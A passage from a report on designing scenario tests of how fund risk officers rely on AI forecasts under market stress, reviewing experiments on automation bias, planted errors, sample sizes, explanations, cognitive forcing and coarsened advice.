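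The Ontario Securities Commission lists this as a risk because a few companies may supply most AI tools, but its experiment did not measure it. Hansen and Lee also cite Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that AI could make crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly.

Studies of older software give some reason for concern. UCLouvain, a Belgian university, summarises research that compared ten years of real brokerage accounts with simulated robo-investors, which were more likely to move into cash during the financial crisis. The Taiwanese robo-adviser likewise moved its clients into less risky funds in 2020. This can protect a client when few investors do it, but if most of the market did it at once, the sales would push prices down further.

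The French robo-adviser's alerts would tend to have the opposite effect, since after a fall they are usually recommendations to buy shares. If many savers followed them, the purchases would support prices. Whether AI advice calms a market therefore depends on what the advice is in a crash and how many people follow it. The savers who received the more stabilising advice were less inclined to take it when prices fell.

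## Designing a scenario test

No published experiment appears to have combined AI advice with market stress, so a fund that wants to know how its risk officers would use an AI forecast in a crash has to test them itself. It can run a scenario test, in which officers work through a scripted situation with the tool while software records what they do. The tester has to choose the decision, the participants, the cases, the advice, the errors in it, the source of stress, the record to keep and what to tell participants afterwards. Several of these choices can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

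### The decision, the participants and the cases

A tester should start with one decision that participants really make and that the tool could change. For the risk officer, that decision is whether to sell part of the portfolio. "How well officers work with the tool" is too vague to score.

Participants should come from the group the fund wants to draw conclusions about. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers answered questions about tutoring, sometimes with a wrong label from an AI. When they saw only the wrong label, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they had no AI suggestions. A test of crowd workers alone would have correctly shown that wrong labels do harm, but would have exaggerated how often tutors answer incorrectly.

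Each case needs a correct answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested veterinary radiologists on dog X-rays that 10 to 13 other radiologists had labelled, and counted a finding as present if at least half of those radiologists had reported it. They picked the images on which the labellers disagreed most, so some of the participants' "errors" may have been reasonable differences of opinion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, avoided this problem in an experiment on criminal cases by having 52 volunteers rate new witness statements beforehand and keeping those that pointed most clearly to guilt or innocence.

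A fund can screen its draft cases in a similar way, using a few experienced officers who will not take the test. They work through the cases with no forecast and no time limit, and the tester keeps those on which nearly all of them reach the same answer. Their agreement also confirms that the evidence needed to reject a bad forecast is on the screen and that a competent officer can recognise it.

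The mix of cases can also affect people's judgement. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, partly to see how such a high rate would affect them. In a large Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ordinary reading detected about five cancers per 1,000 women. Someone who finds cancer in every second scan may start to expect it. Similarly, officers may become more willing to sell if the portfolio breaks its limit on half the mornings in the test. A realistic mix would make the test far too long, but the tester can use the same mix in every condition so that it does not distort the comparison.

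### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

The tester can show the forecast with the case, or withhold it until the officer has given her own answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for their own answer first and four showed the advice straight away (some did both).

Agudo and colleagues had 150 people each judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. One group gave their own judgement before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other group gave theirs afterwards.

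| | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The large gap in the first row shows how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, because the people who scored 66.2% had not yet seen any. Their accuracy fell to 43.2% once they saw it, and the remaining gap between the groups could be due to chance, so judging first gave little protection.

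Scoring also needs to capture partial acceptance of wrong advice. Of the 150 people given the wrong assessment, only 25 accepted it outright, and 58 gave the correct answer. The other 67 must have chosen the only remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Counting only full acceptance would have missed this response, which was the most common.

Asking people to answer before they see the tool's advice can also change how much they rely on it. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 radiologists saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group changed their minds in only about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. On the findings with the most reliable labels, they were less accurate than the first group when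 the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). They seem to have relied on the AI less overall, without becoming much better at choosing when to rely on it. With only 19 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed small differences or measured them inaccurately.

One possible reason is that giving an answer makes people surer of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted the AI's answer were 42% lower. Someone who would switch half the time at one level would switch about 37% of the time at the next level up. Switching less is sensible if the confidence is justified. But if writing down "$8 million"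 makes the officer more confident in that figure, the test has lowered the reliance it was supposed to measure.

A person's first answer can also change a chatbot's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to use a customised GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who used it before scored 85% and those who used it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the chatbot answered first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician working alone in only 3% of cases. A tester who wants independent advice should therefore generate and save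 it before the participant types anything.

The main test should show risk officers the forecast when they would see it at work, and a separate group should decide without it to provide a baseline. A smaller third group can answer before seeing the forecast and then decide again, which lets the tester calculate how often officers correct their mistakes and keep their right answers. The tester can then compare this group's final decisions with the main group's to see how much asking for an initial answer changed people's behaviour.

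### What to plant

A planted error is wrong advice that the tester deliberately includes in a test. Every participant can then see the same error on a case with a known answer, which seldom happens with the tool's own mistakes.

The error should look like one the tool could really make. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that did not show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Giving the officer a plausible forecast based on old prices tests whether she checks it, rather than whether she can react to an obvious failure, such as a forecast that reads "error".

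The test should include cases where the tool fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without the prompts, and 39% when they worked with them. A test for the officer therefore needs some forecasts that are too low as well as some that are too high.

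The size of an error affects whether people accept it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgement, although clinicians have also moved towards an algorithm's estimate when they strongly disagreed with it. If the officer expects a loss of $8 million, she may dismiss a forecast of $60 million as a glitch but take one of $14 million seriously. Nobody can predict how large an error must be before she suspects it, so the tester should plant errors of different sizes.

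The test also needs plenty of correct advice, because if all the advice is wrong, every override looks like good judgement. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding did harm about twice as often as it did good.

### The mammography experiment

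Dratsch, Chen and colleagues describe a much-cited experiment with planted errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

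| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

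As in the Pakistan trial, nobody worked without advice, so the gaps between the last two columns don't measure harm alone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. A tester can rule this out by showing each case with right advice to some participants and wrong advice to others. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that the average reading time fell during the session. Participants may have sped up through practice or because they came to trust the suggestions more.

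*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Because it includes unaided readings, this experiment provides better evidence that the advice caused the errors. It also suggests that experience protects people more than the mammography results imply, but 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers.

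### A live assistant in primary care

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice that changed as a conversation went on. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a language model that answered from a script. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The physicians could not use any other reference sources.

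After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other physicians scored them without knowing whether the assistant had been visible. After statistical adjustment, the diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

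The researchers planted no errors, because the assistant made enough of its own on these deliberately difficult cases. In the other 120 consultations, the assistant still listened and recorded its suggestions, but without showing them. The researchers could then see how often physicians made the same mistakes on their own.

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
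| First diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

After adjustment, physicians matched wrong suggestions 17 percentage points more often when they could see the suggestions, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8. This may be a sign of over-reliance, which a larger experiment would need to confirm.

Seeing the assistant's suggestions made physicians agree with them more often, by 18 points when the suggestions were right and 16 points when they were wrong. The physicians apparently became more willing to accept suggestions in general, without getting better at telling which were good. They still did better overall because the suggestions were right more often than wrong.

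The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to do slight harm on the easiest. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians got wrong without the assistant, and each case had only about three consultations without it. Some cases will have counted as hard only because those physicians happened to get them wrong, which makes the assistant look more helpful on them than it was. The paper's listed affiliations also include the assistant's manufacturer, though the researchers published their data and code.

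### Rare errors

A good tool makes few mistakes, so it is hard to test how users respond to them. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a participant has to see 200 cases on average to encounter four errors. At five minutes a case, this takes almost 17 hours. In a session of 40 cases, about 45% of participants would encounter no errors.

Planting more errors shortens the test but may change how people treat the tool. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with feedback after each one. The automated adviser was correct 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. People rejected more good advice from the less reliable adviser and accepted more bad advice from the more reliable one. If a tester takes a forecast that is normally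 98% accurate and makes it wrong in 30% of cases, officers may therefore be more suspicious of it than they would be at work, and the tester may underestimate their over-reliance.

The 30% error rate in the main part of the mammography experiment is another problem. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an automated aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than none. Participants who notice that many errors might reasonably stop using the tool, and the tester would then learn little about how they use a good one.

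A reasonable compromise is to begin with a long run of correct advice, plant only a few errors per person, and recruit more people. The tester should also report results for the first planted error separately, because participants who catch it may treat all later advice differently.

The tester has to convert her results from the error rate she planted to the tool's error rate at work. Suppose that, in cases officers would have got right alone, stress raises the share of wrong forecasts they accept from 30% to 45%. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time gives 20 wrong forecasts in 1,000 mornings. An officer who is right 70% of the time alone would have been right on 14 of those, if her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated. Stress would then raise the number of correct judgements she gives up from 4.2 to 6.3. If the tool is wrong half the time in a crash, that number would rise from 105 to about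 158 per 1,000 mornings.

### How many people to test

Suppose a tester wants to be able to detect that rise from 30% to 45%. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding one this large if it exists. The number of independent decisions she needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55\,]}{(0.45 - 0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

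The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researcher wants to detect.

Four decisions by one officer carry less information than one decision by each of four officers, because an officer who trusts the tool will tend to accept all four of its errors. The tester therefore multiplies the required number of decisions by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With four decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.6, which raises the requirement from 160 to 256 decisions per group, or 64 people.

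| Planted errors per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 |
| 2 | 96 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 48 |
| 20 | 39 |

With this correlation, she would need at least 32 people per group, however many errors she planted. The table is also based on scoring every planted error. If she scores only the cases officers would have got right without the AI, and those make up 70% of the total, four planted errors give 2.8 useful decisions on average, and she needs about 78 people per group.

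Actual experiments are often smaller than this. The primary-care simulation had only 13 physicians and about 50 consultations with wrong suggestions in each condition, so its uncertain result is unsurprising. Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases but based their power calculation on the number of cases, not physicians. Each physician completed about 3.6 cases. If results from the same physician had a correlation of 0.2, 225 cases would provide about as much information as 148 independent ones.

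Few funds have 128 risk officers, so a study can recruit from several firms or test everyone in both calm and stressed conditions. If each person sees four planted errors in each condition and the correlation stays at 0.2, the second option needs about 32 people in total, because differences in how trusting they are cancel out. But each person then sees eight errors, which gives them more reason to distrust the tool. They may also keep hurrying after the time limit is removed.

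Finding out whether stress makes wrong advice more harmful takes even more people. The tester has to compare two differences, each with its own chance variation, so detecting a 15-point gap between them takes about four times as many decisions overall as detecting a single 15-point difference.

### The record and the debriefing

Besides each decision, the software should record which screens the officer opened, in what order and for how long, along with her own estimate of the loss and her confidence in it. *Looks Fine to Me* also recorded participants' gaze and bodily signals. Some participants checked the agent's work in general ways that could not expose the defect, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An officer who opens the right screen may therefore still misunderstand it.

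The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s for studying pilots, tests what a person has understood about a situation. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A tester could ask the officer how old the tool's data are, whether the market has become more volatile and whether she expects the portfolio to break its limit. If she accepts the forecast, the tester can tell from her answers whether she didn't notice that the data were old or noticed but gave that too little weight.

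Freezing a scenario to ask questions also gives people time to think, which relieves the time pressure, and the questions may hint at what to look for. The tester should therefore freeze only some of the scenarios, at unpredictable moments, and include questions about things that don't matter. If a freeze comes just before a decision on a planted error, she should leave that decision out of the main results.

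In the debriefing, the person running the test should ask participants whether any forecasts seemed wrong before revealing the planted errors. People can be poor at noticing their own lapses at the time. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 users accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. Participants also need to know which forecasts were fake, or they may go back to work distrusting a good tool.

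Participants who have finished can spoil the test by telling colleagues about the errors. Cusacovich and colleagues accepted at most one physician per clinic so that the two conditions wouldn't influence each other. A fund testing a whole team can't do that, but it can hold the sessions close together and reveal the errors only after the last one. It should also promise not to use the results in performance reviews, since officers who fear for their jobs may check far more than usual.

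### A market scenario for the risk officer

The figures in this example scenario are invented. A portfolio holds company bonds, whose prices fall when credit spreads widen. A credit spread is the extra yield investors demand for holding a company's bonds instead of a government's. The portfolio loses $160,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that spreads widen.

To give each case a correct answer that doesn't depend on luck, the fund sets a rule for the exercise. The officer must sell if a typical ten-day swing in spreads could cost more than $10 million:

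$$\text{ten-day loss in dollars} = 160{,}000 \times \text{daily swing} \times \sqrt{10}$$

The daily swing is the typical daily change in spreads, measured in hundredths of a percentage point. The formula multiplies it by the square root of ten, about 3.2, rather than ten, because ups and downs on different days partly cancel out.

1. **8:30, a calm morning.** The officer reviews several portfolios. The daily swing is 12, and the tool's forecasts are correct.
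2. **9:10, a price shock.** A large company misses a payment on its bonds, and spreads widen sharply.
3. **9:12, the forecast.** The tool forecasts a loss of $6.1 million, which is below the limit. A line underneath states that it calculated the daily swing from the past year's prices, up to yesterday's close.
4. **The contrary evidence.** A second screen, one click away, shows that the daily swing is now 30. It also lists the ten-day loss for each size of swing, so the officer doesn't have to calculate it. For a swing of 30, the loss is $15.2 million, so the right decision is to sell.
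5. **9:15, the deadline.** Any order to sell must reach the traders by now.

Other cases should reverse the error, so that selling is not always right. For example, the market may have calmed after a long crisis while the tool still uses a swing of 30, so it recommends an unnecessary sale.

Every officer sees the same price shock, because the shock is evidence as well as a source of stress. The tester varies the pressure separately. Stressed officers have three minutes and two senior managers watching them, while calm officers have 20 minutes and work alone. Within each condition, a third of the officers see the old forecast, a third see one that uses today's swing, and a third see none. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar design, in which 96 participants monitored displays that were 70%,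 85% or 95% reliable, under both low and high workload.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Stressed and calm officers, both without a forecast | What pressure does to officers' own judgement |
| Old forecast and no forecast, calm officers | How much harm a wrong forecast does when there is time to check it |
| Old forecast and no forecast, stressed officers | How much harm it does under pressure |
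| The gap between those two harms | Whether pressure makes wrong advice more damaging |
| Updated forecast and no forecast, stressed officers | Whether officers under pressure can still use good advice |

Suppose 80% of calm officers and 65% of stressed ones make the right decision without a forecast, but only 60% and 40% do with the old forecast. The wrong advice has then lowered the share of right decisions by 20 percentage points among calm officers and 25 among stressed ones. Only a very large test could distinguish that five-point difference from chance.

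The design would need more groups to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the managers. With only one planted error per officer, the test would need a very large number of officers, so each officer should work through several different scenarios, most of them with correct forecasts.

### Whether the results would hold at work

Professionals don't always behave like novices, though *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found poor monitoring in both groups. Testing finance students can reveal confusing screens and badly written cases, but it would be risky to use their error rate as an estimate for officers with 15 years' experience.

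Role play removes the fear of real losses. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* reports an experiment with 843 people in which AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing depended on the answers, and by about 11 points when accuracy had stakes. The stakes had no clear effect on how much the advice reduced people's willingness to withhold judgement. Role play may therefore exaggerate some of the harm from bad advice, but we can't tell from this result what an officer would do with $10 million and her job at risk.

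People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Airport security services avoid this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts. A fund could occasionally insert a false forecast into a normal morning, provided that officers had agreed in general to such tests and that the system revealed the error before any order reached the market. If the market happened to be falling, the stress would be real, but the tester couldn't assign it at random, and a false forecast could do the most damage then.

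A session of a few hours can't show how habits develop over months. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for examinations they did without the tool. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. Still, a fund could repeat its test after three and six months, including some cases without a forecast, to see whether officers' own judgement is getting worse.

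Language models could play the officers and work through thousands of cases overnight, but they may not make the same mistakes as people. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, language models herded much less than finance professionals did, so a tester who had used them in place of traders would have concluded that herding was hardly a problem. A model also has no cortisol response, and telling it to act frightened shows only how it portrays a frightened person.

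Models are more useful for playing the other people in a scenario, such as a trader who phones the officer for a decision, because the tester can check whether the model followed its script. Cusacovich and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of all 260 consultations and found that the simulated patient had not followed its instructions in 16. Excluding those 16 barely changed the main result.

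## Testing explanations, delays and coarser advice

If a scenario test shows that officers accept too many bad forecasts, the fund can try changing the tool to explain each forecast, withhold it until the officer has thought about the case, or replace the dollar figure with a simple warning. The same test can compare these versions if the tester assigns officers to them at random. She should run each version in both calm and stressed conditions, because a change that helps an officer who has 20 minutes may hinder one who has three.

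Most researchers have tested explanations, delays and coarser advice only in calm conditions. The main experiments used neither acute stress nor a falling market, and only a few set a time limit.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help a person tell when a tool's answer is wrong by showing how the tool reached it. This works only if she reads the explanation, it reveals the error, and she acts on it.

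People often seem not to read the explanations that come with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient they would replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient about 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so that ingredient was missing from the list in its explanation. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see the omission. On these meals, people who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without the AI. The researchers did not record what participants looked at, so some may have read the list without noticing the omission.

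Reading an explanation doesn't help if it leaves out the evidence of the error. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested this with 8,860 adults who imagined they had applied for credit. Each judged five decisions that a lender had made with an algorithm's help, and earned money for correct judgements. Three of the decisions were wrong rejections. In the first, the algorithm had counted a debt-collection case that the applicant never had. In the second, it used only debt collection and ignored favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000.

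Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them. The second gave only the factors the algorithm had used and their importance. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. One rule in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) was to accept applicants who had no debt-collection cases and no late payments in the past two years.

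| Share who challenged the wrong rejection | All data listed | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

The full data list made the wrong input slightly harder to spot, perhaps because people had more to look through, but it made faulty logic much easier to challenge. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, not whether it makes sense. The best evidence for this is the harm done by adding the rule, which is the only difference between the last two columns. The data list may have helped for a simpler reason, which is that it showed the applicant's income beside the average for past applicants, about £43,000, while the other explanations left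 income out if the algorithm had not used it.

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72% with the data list), but they judged fewer decisions correctly. A fund that asks officers which explanation they find most useful could therefore choose the worst one.

The overall difference depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. When three out of five decisions were wrong, the group shown the data list did seven points better than the group shown the version with the rule. All four groups judged the algorithm's correct decisions about equally well, so if only one decision in 20 were wrong, the gap would be less than one point. Every group saw an explanation, and the experiment did not put anyone under stress.

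A risk officer would face the same problem. An explanation that gives the dates of the prices used in a forecast can show her that the data are old, but one that lists only the factors in the model won't show her that the model doesn't account for a company's coming default.

Even an explanation that contains the evidence may take too long to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

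### When an explanation makes a tool more persuasive

An explanation can also change what people do without helping them judge the advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They altered some of the AI's input data so that the AI was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer.

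On average, participants had one negative consultation each and corrected 0.6 of their own mistakes after good advice. Those who found the AI more transparent tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects, and that the harmful effect can be larger.

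The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI or how much they trusted it. Participants rated both after the task, so someone who had followed the AI might have called it competent to justify that choice. The published correlation implies about 0.3 more negative consultations per person with explanations than without, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. The researchers also argue that transparency increases harmful changes of mind more readily than helpful ones, but its overall associations with the two were almost identical (0.173 and 0.174). People who found the AI transparent may simply have followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. The task had low stakes and no stress condition.

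Researchers can also vary the form of a language model's explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

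| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists matched a right first diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists matched a wrong first diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

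The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses far less often when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a ranked list, but about as often as when they saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Compared with the diagnosis alone, though, it seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

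The model also got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between those two groups of radiologists. Reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But the researchers found no significant effect on cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The ranked list was wrong on seven cases and the reasoning on four, so the list's errors may also have been easier to believe. To avoid this problem, a tester should settle on the advice first and then write different explanations for it.

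The radiologists had no time limit, so the study can't show whether anyone would read 190 words of reasoning with a queue of scans waiting. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, hurried people who saw explanations seemed, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad. The short rationales in the pension experiment made no detectable difference.

### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they accept the advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements.

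Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing in the meal experiment. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers expected people to use the wait to form their own idea and then compare it with the AI's. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

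| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had never seen the AI. It also did not raise overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing helps only if the tool is right less than about 80% of the time. With a tool that is right half the time, as the officer's might be in a crash, it would add about seven points.

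Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, forcing helped both people who enjoy such thinking and people who don't to find the right ingredient after wrong advice, but only the first group clearly improved at also choosing the best replacement.

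Designers can also use forcing selectively. In one experiment from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust was above eight out of ten had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before they could answer. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below five, the system showed an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice, but this did not reduce under-reliance. Pauses seem more useful for making people doubt advice than for persuading them to accept it.

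### A delay against a deadline

Requiring a stressed officer to answer before she sees the AI's advice takes time that she lacks. Suppose she has 30 minutes before the market opens to review 40 portfolios, and each takes as long as a timed puzzle in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues: 41 seconds if she sees the advice first and 55 if she answers first. With advice first, she finishes in just over 27 minutes. If she answers first every time, she needs almost 37 minutes, so she has reviewed only 32 portfolios when the market opens.

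Reducing her over-reliance on the tool for 32 portfolios may not justify leaving eight unreviewed. But if she has to answer first only on the five largest, the whole job takes 28.5 minutes and she still meets the deadline. The fund then gets her independent judgement on the portfolios where a mistake would cost most.

A delay is riskier when it falls just before a single urgent decision. In the market scenario, the officer has three minutes between the forecast and the deadline, so a 30-second wait leaves her two and a half minutes to check the forecast. That is plenty if she only needs to open one screen, but too little if a full check takes three minutes. Having less time after the forecast may also make her more likely to ignore a correct warning, as the experiment by Cao and others suggests.

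A test can separate the benefit of thinking first from the cost of lost time:

| Group | Wait before the forecast | Time left after it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 3 minutes |
| Delayed, same deadline | 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Delayed, later deadline | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the delay is worthwhile under a real deadline. If only the third group beats the first, the pause helps the officers but takes more time than the deadline allows. Swaroop and colleagues came closest to such a test. They required a first answer and used timers, but the timers did not stop anyone from continuing. Buçinca and colleagues set no deadline.

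### Why less detail can help

A designer can remove detail from the advice instead of adding information or time. Suppose the fund wants the officer to sell when the chance of breaking the limit is above 50%. The tool estimates the chance at 60%, and she estimates it at 30%. If her estimate adds no information to the tool's, she should sell. But if she averages the two figures, she gets 45% and holds.

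Now suppose the tool shows only "above 50%", and she knows that forecasts in this category average 80%. Averaging 80% with her own 30% gives 55%, so she sells. She still gives her own reading too much weight, but the broader category leads her to the right decision.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, call this method calibrated because the cut-off has to be in the right place. With a cut-off of 70%, the same forecast would appear as "below 70%" and push her towards holding. When the person's own reading adds nothing, their theory puts the best cut-off close to the point at which someone who saw only the tool's figure would change her decision. If a missed loss costs $M$ and a needless sale costs $N$, that point is

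$$p = \frac{N}{M + N}$$

With equal costs, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed loss costs four times as much as a needless sale, it falls to 20%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
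|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

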